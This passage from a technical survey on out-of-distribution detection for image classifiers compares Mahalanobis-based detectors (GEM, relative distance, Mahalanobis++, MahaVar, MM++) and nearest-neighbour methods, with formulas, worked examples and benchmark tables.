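and |S| is the determinant of S. Morteza and Li therefore proposed a score that keeps the whole sum, which they named GEM, for Gaussian mixture based energy measurement:

GEM(z) = log Σⱼ exp(−½Dⱼ(z)) = log p(z) + log(Cβ)

GEM is the energy score with −½Dⱼ in place of the logits. It differs from the log-density only by a constant, so if the Gaussian model is correct, a threshold on GEM is equivalent to a threshold on the density. For classes of unequal size, each term in the sum needs the weight πⱼ.

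Morteza and Li's one-feature example from earlier, with class means of 2 and −2 and variance 1, also shows where the smallest distance and GEM differ.

| z | Density p(z) | MSP | −½ × smallest distance | GEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | 0.50 | −2.00 | −1.31 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.9997 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.027 | >0.9999 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| 6 | 0.00007 | >0.9999 | −8.00 | −8.00 |

MSP keeps rising beyond the class means, so any MSP threshold that flags the point at 0 also accepts the point at 6, where training data are about 800 times less dense than at 0. The smallest distance ranks these two points correctly, but it gives 0 and 4 the same score, although the density at 0 is twice as high because both classes contribute equally there. The smallest distance uses only one class, whereas GEM uses both and ranks all four points correctly.

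In practice this correction is almost always tiny. The log-sum-exp is never less than its largest term and never exceeds it by more than log C:

maxⱼ(−½Dⱼ) ≤ GEM ≤ maxⱼ(−½Dⱼ) + log C

GEM exceeds its largest term by at most 2.3 for ten classes and 4.6 for 100, and it reaches this limit only if all the class means are equally far away. If there are two classes and the squared distance to the second mean is 10 greater than to the first, the excess is only 0.007. By comparison, −½Dᵢ has a standard deviation of about 16 among ordinary images of one class when K = 512.

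Morteza and Li compared the detectors on a 40-layer WideResNet and averaged the results over six far-OOD sets. AUROC and FPR95 are percentages.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.04 | 90.90 | 80.41 | 75.53 |
| ODIN | 35.71 | 91.09 | 74.64 | 77.43 |
| Energy score | 33.01 | 91.88 | 73.60 | 79.56 |
| Mahalanobis | 36.96 | 93.24 | 57.01 | 82.70 |
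| GEM | 37.21 | 93.23 | 57.03 | 82.67 |

GEM and the Mahalanobis detector perform almost identically, as expected from the bound. Morteza and Li copied every row except GEM's from Liu and colleagues' 2020 paper on the energy score, so the remaining differences might not come from the formula. Morteza and Li emphasise that GEM's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 is 16.57 points lower than the energy score's, but the Mahalanobis detector's is lower by almost the same amount. On CIFAR-10, the energy score has the lowest FPR95 of all five detectors.

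### The relative Mahalanobis distance

A more serious problem than the choice between the minimum and the log-sum-exp is the number of directions that Dᵢ adds up. If the features are Gaussian and OOD images vary in some direction just as ID images do, that direction adds a random amount with mean 1 and variance 2 for either kind of image. Hundreds of such directions can drown out the few that distinguish the two. In Morteza and Li's simulations, GEM accepted more OOD samples as the number of dimensions rose from 100 to 1,000, although the distance between the ID and OOD means stayed the same. (They also proved that more classes make detection harder in this model.)

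Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed subtracting the uninformative part. They fit one additional Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the class labels. If μ is its mean, S₀ its covariance and D₀(z) the squared Mahalanobis distance to it, the new score is

−minᵢ [Dᵢ(z) − D₀(z)]

Up to constants, this is twice the largest log-likelihood ratio log pᵢ(z) − log p₀(z), where pᵢ is the Gaussian of class i and p₀ is the one for all classes together.

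Linderman and colleagues give a good reason for using this ratio. They consider a model in which the class means come from a Gaussian and the next image always has some chance of belonging to a new class. Since the new class's mean could lie anywhere in that Gaussian, the best prediction for its features is a broad Gaussian much like p₀. If the classes are equally large, have many images each, and are narrow compared with the distances between them, the log-odds that an image belongs to a known class are close to half the relative score plus a constant, with an error of little more than log C. In effect, p₀ serves as a guess at the density of OOD features, which is reasonable for near-OOD images, since they resemble the known classes, but less reasonable for handwritten digits.

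### Which directions cancel

The covariance of all training features is the sum of two parts, as in *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026):

S₀ = S + S_between

S_between, the covariance of the class means, has rank at most C − 1. We can choose coordinates in which S is the identity matrix and S_between is diagonal. Along one of these coordinate directions, let u be the image's position relative to μ, let a be the position of class mean i, and let v be the variance of the class means. The direction contributes

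(u − a)² − u²/(1 + v)

to Dᵢ − D₀. If the class means all coincide in this direction, a and v are zero and the contribution is u² − u² = 0. At most C − 1 directions therefore affect the score. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, that leaves only 9 of 512.

The cancellation can also be partial, because the coefficient of u² is v/(1 + v). A direction in which the class means vary much less than the images within a class gets little weight. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-1k, the 1,000 class means can span all 768 dimensions, so no direction has to cancel completely.

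In the two-feature example, S₀ = diag(17, 0.25), which gives the distances below.

| Point | Distance to nearest class mean | D₀ | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0), a class mean | 0 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| (6, 0) | 4 | 2.12 | 1.88 |
| (4, 2) | 16 | 16.94 | −0.94 |
| (0, 0), midway between the classes | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The plain detector gives (4, 2) and (0, 0) the same score, but the relative distance separates them. This helps if new classes tend to fall between the known ones and the second feature measures something irrelevant, such as brightness. However, the relative distance depends only on the first feature, as the logits do in this example, so it treats (4, 2) and even (4, 200) as just as typical as the class mean. It avoids the main fault of MSP because it keeps growing beyond the class means, reaching 55.5 at (12, 0).

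### Near-OOD experiments

Ren and colleagues first demonstrated the problem in a simulation with 1,024 dimensions. Two ID classes had means of −1 and 1 in the first dimension, the OOD data had means of −3 and 3, and all other dimensions had the same distribution for every group. The standard deviation was 0.25. The AUROC was 83.13% with the plain distance and 100% with the relative distance.

A short calculation explains the first figure. The OOD means are eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which adds 64 to the squared distance. The other 1,023 dimensions add noise with a standard deviation of about 45 to every image's squared distance. The difference between the squared distances of an OOD image and an ID image includes noise from both, with a standard deviation of about 66, so a normal approximation predicts an AUROC of 83.4%. The simulation shows that the correction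 works when all the signal lies in the direction that separates the classes, but Ren and colleagues built that condition into the data.

They found a similar pattern in a real network, a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. OOD images had clearly larger distances than ID images in the 120 directions with the most variance, and about the same distances in the rest. Using only the top directions improved AUROC, which peaked at 79.72% with the first 76, but choosing 76 required OOD images. The relative distance has no such setting to tune and reached about 81%.

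The AUROCs below, in percent, are from the same paper. CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions.

| Network | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10: plain | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10: relative | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100: plain | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100: relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, trained from scratch | 74.91 | 81.01 | 88.49 | 89.71 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained only | 67.19 | 79.91 | 84.88 | 89.73 |
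| CLIP, pretrained only | 71.40 | 81.83 | 83.57 | 91.19 |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned on the ID set | 94.42 | 93.09 | 99.87 | 98.82 |

(The first dataset in each pair is ID.) The relative distance is much better for the pretrained networks and for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100. On the Wide ResNet, however, it beats MSP by less than one point (MSP achieved 80.14% and 89.27%). Ren and colleagues also tested BiT, a pretrained ResNet, but its CIFAR-100 figures are identical to two decimals before and after fine-tuning, so one pair is probably a copying mistake.

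For the fine-tuned ViT, the plain distance works better than the relative distance. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes most of the features useful for telling ID from OOD images. If so, some of them must be useful for reasons other than separating the classes. On CIFAR-10, the relative distance uses at most nine directions. The plain distance uses all 768 and does better, which suggests that some of the other directions contain information about OOD images.

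The relative distance was also more stable during training in an experiment on bacterial DNA sequences. Between training steps 50,000 and 500,000, the test accuracy of a small convolutional network rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, but the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 66.2% to 53.1%. The AUROC of the relative distance improved with the accuracy and then levelled off.

### Does the correction hurt far-OOD detection?

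Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiments suggest that it might. They used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set, and ranked the 512 principal directions of its feature space by the variance of all training features. The top nine were enough to classify CIFAR-10 images with 94.1% accuracy, the same as all 512. The other 503 gave only 20.5% accuracy, but the Mahalanobis distance computed from them alone detected SVHN with an AUROC of 93.94%, as well as the full distance did. Nearly the same 503 directions would cancel in the relative distance.

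They also found that D₀ alone, which uses no class information, achieved 93.92% on this task. On near-OOD images, Ren and colleagues measured 83.81% for D₀ with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and 52.88%, barely above chance, with CIFAR-100. Subtracting D₀ should therefore help most for CIFAR-100 classifiers, where it is almost pure noise, and might hurt detection of images like SVHN. The Wide ResNet results fit the first prediction, with a gain of 6.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.2 on CIFAR-10.

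But the harm does not appear in the far-OOD averages on the shared benchmark. Lakkapragada and colleagues ran both distances on the OpenOOD v1.5 networks and obtained these AUROCs, in percent.

| ID set | Near-OOD: plain | Near-OOD: relative | Far-OOD: plain | Far-OOD: relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.20 | 89.80 | 89.72 | 92.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.69 | 80.15 | 69.39 | 82.92 |
| ImageNet-1k | 55.44 | 76.99 | 74.25 | 86.38 |

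The relative distance does better than the plain distance in every column, by more than 20 points for near-OOD images on the two harder sets. The far-OOD figures are averages over several image sets, so the relative distance could still do worse on one of them. Even so, Kamoi and Kobayashi's result for one network and one OOD set is a weak reason to prefer the plain distance for far-OOD images in general.

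Lakkapragada and colleagues also tried reducing the features to their main principal components before fitting the Gaussians. On CIFAR-100, keeping 128 of the 512 components raised the plain distance's near-OOD AUROC from 58.69% to 73.68% but left the relative distance's AUROC almost unchanged, at 80.12%. We would expect this if the discarded directions mostly added noise, since the relative distance already gives them little or no weight. On ImageNet-1k, keeping 512 components slightly lowered the plain distance's AUROC, from 55.44% to 53.78%. The 1,000 class means can span up to 999 directions, so the reduction may have removed useful ones too.

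The advantage extends to many newer ImageNet models. Janiak and colleagues found that the relative distance beat the plain one in most settings, with the largest gains for networks pretrained on other data and not fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. In those networks, much of the variation in the features is unrelated to the 1,000 classes, and a Gaussian fitted to all the data can capture it.

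## Normalized features: Mahalanobis++ on 44 ImageNet models

The Mahalanobis detector works well on some networks and badly on others, and a more accurate classifier doesn't necessarily give a better detector. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) begins by comparing two transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The SwinV2-B is more accurate on ImageNet-1k than the ViT-B/16 (87.1% versus 84.5%), but the detector's FPR95 on NINCO was 58.2% with the SwinV2-B and 31.3% with the ViT. On the SwinV2-B, the detector did worse than MSP, the simplest baseline, which had an FPR95 of 48.2%.

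Mahalanobis++ traces the problem to the feature norm ‖z‖ (the length of the feature vector), which varies much more in the SwinV2-B than it would under the Gaussian model. Dividing each feature vector by its norm before fitting the Gaussians lowered the SwinV2-B's FPR95 on NINCO to 31.3%, the same as the ViT's.

### Testing the Gaussian fit

Under the detector's model of Gaussian classes with a shared covariance matrix S, images of one class should have feature vectors of nearly the same length. If S has eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_K, and aⱼ is the component of the class mean μᵢ along the jth eigenvector, then

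average of ‖z‖² = trace(S) + ‖μᵢ‖²

variance of ‖z‖² = Σⱼ (2λⱼ² + 4λⱼaⱼ²)

The SwinV2-B has K = 1,024 features. If every eigenvalue were 1 and ‖μᵢ‖² were 1,024, the squared norm would average 2,048 with a standard deviation of 78, so a typical norm would be within about 2% of the average. Real eigenvalues are unequal, which makes the norms vary more. Müller and Hein therefore also drew samples from the Gaussians they had fitted to the SwinV2-B's features, and the norms of these samples still varied little within each class. The norms of the real training features varied strongly, both between and within classes, and had heavy tails, with extreme values much more common than in a Gaussian.

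Mahalanobis++ also uses quantile plots to compare the features with a Gaussian along three directions, after subtracting the class mean from each feature vector. The SwinV2-B and DeiT3, another transformer, again had heavy tails. However, these plots pool all the classes, so they don't show whether individual classes are non-Gaussian or only differ in variance. If half the classes had a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, the pooled data would contain nearly five times as many values beyond three standard deviations as a Gaussian does, even if every class were Gaussian. The norms within each class are better evidence against the Gaussian shape.

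A third test compares the covariance Sᵢ of each class with the shared S. It takes a random direction, in coordinates where S is the identity matrix, and squares the relative difference between the variance of the class and the shared variance. The average over all directions is

deviation = (2 trace(A²) + trace(A)²) / (K(K + 2)), where A = S^(−1/2) (Sᵢ − S) S^(−1/2)

The table below gives the average over the 1,000 classes. The square root of that average, in brackets, is a rough measure of how far a class's variance typically is from the shared variance.

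| Network | Original features | Normalized features |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 (51%) | 0.12 (35%) |
| DeiT3-B/16 | 0.24 (49%) | 0.15 (39%) |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained with CLIP | 0.17 (41%) | 0.08 (28%) |
| ViT-B/16, augreg2 | 0.14 (37%) | 0.07 (26%) |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 0.05 (22%) | 0.05 (22%) |

The last row is the ViT from the opening comparison, trained with augreg, a recipe of carefully chosen image augmentation and regularization. Its norms and quantile plots were also close to what the Gaussian model predicts, but its classes don't have exactly the same covariance. With about 1,200 Gaussian samples per class, sampling error would add only about 0.002 to the deviation, so most of the 0.05 reflects real differences between classes. Linderman and colleagues reached the same conclusion for a ViT-B/16.

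### Why short feature vectors escape detection

On the SwinV2-B, images with longer feature vectors had larger Mahalanobis distances, whether they were ID or OOD. To test the effect of length on its own, Müller and Hein multiplied the features of the NINCO images by a factor α and left the ID features unchanged. The detector flagged every OOD image at α = 2. It accepted all of them from about α = 0.5 down to α = 0, where the NINCO feature vectors are all zero.

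It is odd that a detector built on class clusters should accept the origin. The squared distance from the scaled features to a class mean shows how this can happen:

Dᵢ(αz) = α² zᵀS⁻¹z − 2α μᵢᵀS⁻¹z + μᵢᵀS⁻¹μᵢ

At α = 0 only the last term remains, the squared Mahalanobis distance between the class mean and the origin. Training images have an average squared distance of K = 1,024 from their class means, so the zero vector looks ordinary if any of the 1,000 class means is within about that squared distance of the origin. Variation in the norms makes this more likely because it increases the variance along the lines from the origin to the class means, which shrinks Mahalanobis distances in those directions.

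Plain black images are an extreme case because they contain so little detail that they often produce weak activations and a short z. Bitterwolf and colleagues included such images and various types of noise in 17 simple tests that any detector should pass. Müller and Hein counted a test as failed if the FPR95 was 10% or more. The Mahalanobis detector failed 5 of the 17 with a ConvNeXtV2 (a modern convolutional network), 10 with a SwinV2 and 14 with a ViT pretrained with CLIP. With normalized features, it passed all 17 on each network.

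On many of the networks, the natural OOD images in NINCO tended to have larger feature norms than ImageNet images. Earlier researchers had reported smaller norms for OOD images, but mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time. The plain detector benefits when OOD norms are large. Its failures on NINCO come from the many images whose norms are small enough to hide how unusual their directions are.

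### Dividing by the length

Mahalanobis++ replaces z with

ẑ = z/‖z‖

and computes the class means and the covariance matrix from these normalized features. It normalizes new images in the same way, and the rest of the detector stays the same.

An example with two features and two classes shows the effect of normalization. Class A has four training images, at (1, 0.25), (1, −0.25), (7, 1.75) and (7, −1.75). They lie in two directions close to the first axis, and the last two vectors are seven times as long as the first two. Class B is the same with the features swapped. The class means are (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the shared covariance is 5.28 times the identity matrix. After normalization, the means are (0.97, 0) and (0, 0.97), and the shared covariance is 0.029 times the identity matrix.

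| Point | Squared distance, original features | Squared distance, normalized features |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.25), training image | 1.72 | 2.00 |
| (7, 1.75), training image | 2.28 | 2.00 |
| (2, 2), between the classes | 1.51 | 19.35 |
| (4, 4), between the classes | 3.03 | 19.35 |
| (40, 10), very long | 264.33 | 2.00 |

With the original features, the point (2, 2) scores as more typical than any training image, although its direction is unlike any of theirs. The shared covariance is wide enough to cover the large differences in length, so large differences in direction also add little to the distance. Normalization gives (2, 2) and (4, 4) the same high distance. The last row shows the drawback: a point nearly six times as long as any training image becomes indistinguishable from one.

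Normalization brought the quantile plots closer to a Gaussian and, as the earlier table shows, made the class variances more alike for every network except the augreg ViT. It also spread the false alarms more evenly across classes. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the plain detector on SwinV2-B flagged images from 634 of the 1,000 classes, and Mahalanobis++ from 728. If every ID image were equally likely to be flagged, more than 900 classes would have flagged images, so the shared covariance still suits some classes much better than others.

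### Results on the 44 models

Müller and Hein ran the detectors on 44 public ImageNet-1k classifiers, including transformers and convolutional networks of many sizes. They also normalized the features for the relative Mahalanobis distance of Ren and colleagues. These are the average FPR95s, in percent.

| OOD sets | Plain | Plain, normalized | Relative | Relative, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
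| NINCO | 53.8 | 42.9 | 49.2 | 43.2 |
| Near-OOD (SSB-hard, NINCO) | 62.5 | 52.9 | 58.8 | 53.3 |
| Far-OOD (iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O) | 29.1 | 23.0 | 30.5 | 29.3 |
| All five | 42.5 | 34.9 | 41.8 | 38.9 |

Without normalization, the relative distance does better than the plain one on near-OOD images and slightly worse on far-OOD images. With normalization, it loses its near-OOD advantage and falls more than six points behind on far-OOD images. Much of what the relative distance corrects may therefore be variation in the feature norm, which inflates both the distance to the class means and the distance to the overall mean. Once the features have equal lengths, subtracting the distance to the overall mean mainly removes useful information.

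Normalization lowered the five-set average of the plain distance on 41 of the 44 models. The effect varies greatly between models, as the following selection shows. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Accuracy | NINCO FPR95, plain | NINCO FPR95, normalized | Five-set FPR95, plain | Five-set FPR95, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 87.1 | 58.2 | 31.3 | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 88.2 | 34.6 | 18.4 | 27.8 | 18.8 |
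| EVA02-L/14, a large transformer | 90.1 | 22.2 | 18.6 | 19.7 | 17.7 |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 84.5 | 31.3 | 35.7 | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| ViT-B/16, augreg2 | 85.1 | 69.8 | 45.9 | 54.2 | 38.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.9 | 69.9 | 61.0 | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 78.7 | 98.3 | 59.6 | 95.5 | 44.5 |

The two augreg models are the most informative pair. They were fine-tuned from the same ImageNet-21k checkpoint with different learning rates and augmentation. The augreg2 model classifies slightly better, but its FPR95 on NINCO without normalization is more than twice as high. Training details that barely affect accuracy can thus determine whether the Mahalanobis detector works. Normalization removes much of the increase in FPR95 but not all of it, so the second recipe must have changed more than the feature norm.

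Two of the three exceptions are augreg ViTs, the base model in the table and a large one whose average FPR95 rose from 21.0% to 23.9%. Their norms already fit the Gaussian model, so normalization had little to correct. The third is the ordinary ResNet-50, whose near-OOD FPR95 fell from 75.5% to 65.4% but whose far-OOD FPR95 rose from 32.2% to 43.0%. A ResNet-101 showed the same pattern less strongly. In these two ResNets, the norm probably helps distinguish far-OOD images.

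The contrastive ResNet-50 is an outlier in the other direction. Its training loss compares normalized features, so it barely constrains their original lengths, and the plain detector accepted 95.5% of OOD images. Without this model, the average gain over the others falls from 7.6 points to 6.6.

The performance of Mahalanobis++ depends on the shared covariance matrix as well as on normalization. Cosine similarity, which also ignores feature length but does not use the covariance matrix, had an FPR95 of 45.9% on NINCO with the SwinV2-B, compared with 31.3% for Mahalanobis++. It did better than Mahalanobis++ on only two of the 44 models, by about one point each time.

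Normalization also lowered the FPR95 on CIFAR, from 52.5% to 44.1% on average over eight networks for CIFAR-100 and from 33.8% to 24.5% over five networks for CIFAR-10. The average reduction of 8.4 points on CIFAR-100 is slightly larger than the one on ImageNet, although Müller and Hein describe the differences on CIFAR-100 as smaller. When Kim and Yoon repeated the comparison on OpenOOD's ResNet-18 networks, normalization raised the average AUROC from 66.9% to 82.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 88.1% to 90.8% on CIFAR-10.

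### Predicting success from the training features

The augreg exceptions suggest that the best treatment of the norm depends on the network. Janiak and colleagues looked for properties of the ID features that predict how well a Mahalanobis detector will work, so that a developer could judge a network without any OOD images. They found that a combination of two geometric quantities was a better guide than classification accuracy, which was unreliable.

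One is the local intrinsic dimension m, the number of directions in which the features vary within a small neighbourhood. If points fill an m-dimensional region evenly, the number within distance r of a given point grows in proportion to rᵐ. The distances r₁, …, r_k from a point to its k nearest neighbours therefore give the estimate

m = −[(1/k) Σⱼ log(rⱼ/r_k)]⁻¹

which Janiak and colleagues averaged over the dataset with k = 50. The other quantity is the slope s of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the eigenvalues of S_within, ordered from largest to smallest. A steep slope means that the classes vary far more in some directions than in others, so the inverse covariance weights the directions very unequally.

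Across their models, a lower product m|s| correlated with better detection for the plain distance, the relative distance and the distance D₀ to a single overall Gaussian. This correlation among existing models doesn't establish that changing m or s would improve a particular detector.

To change the geometry directly, they generalized normalization to

φ(z) = z/‖z‖^β

which leaves the direction alone and changes the length to ‖z‖^(1−β). Setting β = 0 keeps the original features, and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. If one feature vector is four times as long as another, β = 0.5 reduces the ratio to two, a negative β increases it, and a β above 1 makes the longer vector the shorter one. In a search from −2 to 2, the best value differed widely between networks and between OOD sets.

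They then chose β for each network using only ImageNet training images. The table below shows the average FPR95, in percent, over the same five OOD sets as before. The networks in the first four rows were pretrained on a larger dataset and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k.

| Network | β = 0 | β = 1 | Chosen β |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 35.7 | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| ViT-L | 25.3 | 28.2 | 25.3 |
| ViT, pretrained with CLIP | 33.5 | 27.8 | 26.4 |
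| EVA02 | 40.8 | 38.2 | 39.5 |
| Average of all 12 networks | 37.2 | 36.0 | 35.3 |

The chosen β improves on full normalization by only 0.7 points on average. It mainly helps by avoiding the damage to the two ViTs in the first rows while keeping the gain for CLIP. Full normalization would have been better for EVA02. Normalization itself improved results much less here than in Müller and Hein's experiments (1.2 points against 7.6), but these 12 networks are all transformers, and their larger study included several kinds of network that benefited greatly.

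The selection rule is harder to justify than the correlation. One might expect it to pick the β with the lowest m|s|. Instead, it picks the most pronounced turning point of m|s| inside the search range, which is often a maximum. Janiak and colleagues point out that a pattern across networks need not hold when β changes within one network. They also offer a partial explanation based on how much the logarithm of the score varies among ID images. Each squared Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary squared distance to the class mean, multiplied by a factor that depends on the direction:

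Dᵢ(z) = ‖z − μᵢ‖² · Σⱼ pⱼ/λⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of the squared displacement along the jth eigenvector of S. The two factors usually vary in opposite directions and partly cancel, so reducing the variation in length can weaken this cancellation. As β increased, the variation in the logarithm of the score rose for a ViT but fell for CLIP and BEiTv2, another transformer. This fits the gains and losses in the table.

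### MahaVar: using the distances to all classes

Mahalanobis++ still uses only the distance to the nearest class mean. MahaVar, the detector of Kim and Yoon, also rewards images whose nearest class mean stands out from the rest, as it usually does for ID images. It adds the variance of the distances across the C classes:

MahaVar(z) = −minᵢ Dᵢ(ẑ) + α Varᵢ[Dᵢ(ẑ)]

The weight α here is a setting of the detector, unrelated to the scaling factor in the NINCO experiment. What the variance measures is easiest to see with ordinary distances and the exact simplex that neural collapse produces. If P projects a vector onto the directions that separate the class means, and R is the length of each centred class mean, then

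Varᵢ ‖z − μᵢ‖² = 4R² ‖P(z − μ)‖² / (C − 1)

For ten classes, this gives 0 at the overall mean μ, 0.11R⁴ halfway to a class mean and 0.44R⁴ at the class mean. The variance therefore measures how much of a feature vector lies in the directions that distinguish the classes. Two images equally far from their nearest class mean can have different variances if more of one image's distance comes from directions unrelated to the classes.

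Kim and Yoon tested the parts of the score separately on ImageNet-1k. The figures are averages over three models (ResNet-50, Swin-B and ViT-B) and the five OOD sets.

| Score | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance alone | 59.91 | 88.90 |
| Plain Mahalanobis distance | 80.24 | 62.86 |
| Plain distance and variance, original features | 86.76 | 52.33 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 87.75 | 47.42 |
| MahaVar | 88.64 | 44.74 |

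Adding the variance helps much more with the original features than with the normalized ones. The formula suggests that, without normalization, the variance tends to grow with the length of the feature vector, so adding it offsets the plain distance's bias in favour of short vectors over long ones. Normalization removes this bias more directly, which leaves less for the variance to improve.

The remaining gain varied by network and OOD set. It was 1.19 AUROC points on the ResNet-50 and 1.20 on the Swin-B, but only 0.30 on the ViT-B, which has too few features for an exact simplex. FPR95 fell from 22.2% to 16.1% on iNaturalist but rose from 35.3% to 35.8% on Textures.

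Unlike Mahalanobis++, MahaVar has a parameter, α, that must be tuned on OOD validation images. The best α was between 0.05 and 0.1, depending on the network. Raising it to 0.2 on the ResNet-50 reduced the validation AUROC from 92.75% to 89.30%. A variant that uses a ratio instead of the weighted sum needs no α and did slightly better on the ResNet-50, with an FPR95 of 39.96% compared with 41.27%. If that result holds on other networks, the ratio would be the more practical choice.

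### Combining normalized features from several layers

Normalization also makes it easier to combine layers, because different layers can produce feature vectors of very different lengths. The original detector of Lee and colleagues computed one distance per layer and added them up with tuned weights. *MM++* (Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues, 2026) instead joins the features of several layers into one vector and computes a single Mahalanobis distance.

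The difference matters when layers are correlated. Suppose two layers contribute one feature each, and within a class both features have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) have the same squared distance in each layer, 2.25, so any weighted sum of the two distances gives them the same score. The joint distance accounts for the correlation, so the squared distance is 2.4 for the first point and 45 for the second, where the layers disagree.

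MM++ chooses its layers from the training data. For each layer, it normalizes the features, estimates the shared covariance and divides each eigenvalue by their total, so that they add up to 1. If qⱼ is the jth of these shares, the entropy

H = −Σⱼ qⱼ log qⱼ

is high when the features vary about equally in all directions and low when a few directions dominate. MM++ then divides H by the number of features in the layer. It always keeps the penultimate layer and adds the layers where this ratio drops most from the layer before, on the theory that such drops mark the places where the network discards detail and keeps class information.

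This criterion is sensitive to layer width. With equal variance in all directions, H is the logarithm of the number of features, so the ratio is 0.048 for 96 features and 0.027 for 192. The ratio can therefore drop sharply between two layers when the width doubles, even if the network compresses nothing. This does not affect a standard ViT, whose layers all have the same width, but it could affect the choice of layers in networks such as Swin and ConvNeXt, which widen from stage to stage.

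Joining layers also makes the covariance matrix larger and harder to estimate. Two layers of a ViT-B/16 already give 1,536 features. MM++ stabilises the estimate with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which mixes S with a multiple of the identity matrix:

S_shrunk = (1 − γ)S + γ (trace(S)/K) I

Here K is the length of the joined vector, and γ comes from a formula applied to the training features. The number of layers is the only setting to choose, and fitting the detector requires no OOD images.

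Hossain and colleagues report that MM++ consistently beat the other detectors they tested when the classifier was trained on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with very unequal class sizes. Their near-OOD sets include ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, which contain new photographs, corrupted images and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. Detecting these images is a different task from detecting a new class. A detector that uses earlier layers may well be more sensitive to such changes in appearance. That would lower its score in OpenOOD's broader test, which treats corrupted and restyled images as ID.

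## Density without a fixed shape: nearest neighbours and normalizing flows

The Mahalanobis detectors assume that the features of each class follow a Gaussian, but in networks such as the SwinV2-B they are far from Gaussian. Two other families of detectors estimate the density without choosing its shape in advance. Nearest-neighbour detectors store the training features and measure how far a new image's features are from them. Normalizing flows are neural networks that learn the density from the training features.

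### The distance to the k-th neighbour

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, introduced the standard nearest-neighbour detector for classifiers. It works as follows.

1. Compute the penultimate features z of every training image, divide each vector by its length, and store the results.
2. Compute and normalize the features of the new image in the same way.
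3. Find the distance r from the new vector to its k-th nearest stored vector.
4. Use −r as the score.

The detector needs no class labels, means or covariance matrix. Two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ are √(2 − 2 cos θ) apart, so ranking images by r is the same as ranking them by their k-th highest cosine similarity to a training image.

Normalization is essential here. On an ImageNet-1k network trained with a contrastive loss, leaving it out raised the average FPR95 by 61 points. The ID images had longer feature vectors than the OOD images, so even ID vectors that were nearest neighbours could be far apart.

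Sun and colleagues justified dropping the Gaussian model by testing the features of each class for normality, and the test rejected normality at the 5% level. With many samples, such a test can reject a distribution for deviations too small to matter, so detection results are better evidence. Ghosal, Sun and Li (2023), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, compared nearest neighbours with the Mahalanobis distance, using normalized features for both. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 was 47.2% with nearest neighbours and 56.9% with the Mahalanobis distance. When they trained the DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the figures were 58.3% and 87.7%.

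### From distance to density

Suppose the density is roughly constant within a distance r of z. The ball of radius r around z has volume V rᴷ, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in K dimensions. A share p(z) V rᴷ of all ID images should therefore fall inside it. If r is the distance to the k-th of n training vectors, the observed share is k/n. Setting the two equal gives

p(z) ≈ k / (n V rᴷ)

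Only r varies between images, so ranking images by r also ranks them by estimated density. Normalized vectors lie on the surface of a sphere, which has one dimension fewer, so the exponent becomes K − 1, but the ranking stays the same.

The exponent does affect how strongly the estimated density depends on distance. If one image is 1.5 times as far from its k-th neighbour as another, its estimated density is 1.5⁹ ≈ 38 times lower in 9 dimensions and about 10⁹⁰ times lower in 512. A density 100 times lower corresponds to a distance 67% greater in 9 dimensions but only 0.9% greater in 512. If the data really filled a 512-dimensional space, small errors in the distance r would hide large differences in density.

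Sun and colleagues also proved that a threshold on r is equivalent to the best possible decision based on the estimated densities. The proof assumes that OOD features are spread evenly over the region where ID density is low.

### How many neighbours, and what they cost

To choose k, Sun and colleagues tried ten values from 1 to 5,000 using a validation procedure from earlier work. The chosen values look different relative to the number of training images per class.

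| Training set | Images per class | k | k as a share of one class | k/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 50 | 1% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 200 | 40% | 0.4% |
| ImageNet-1k | roughly 1,200 | 1,000 | about 80% | 0.08% |

On CIFAR-10, the 50th neighbour is still local. On ImageNet-1k, if an image's neighbours mostly belong to one class, a ball containing 1,000 of them takes in nearly the whole class. The density can't be close to constant across such a ball, so r then measures the distance to the whole class cluster more than the density at one point. This makes the detector more similar to the class-mean methods than its derivation suggests, although it doesn't require the cluster to be Gaussian.

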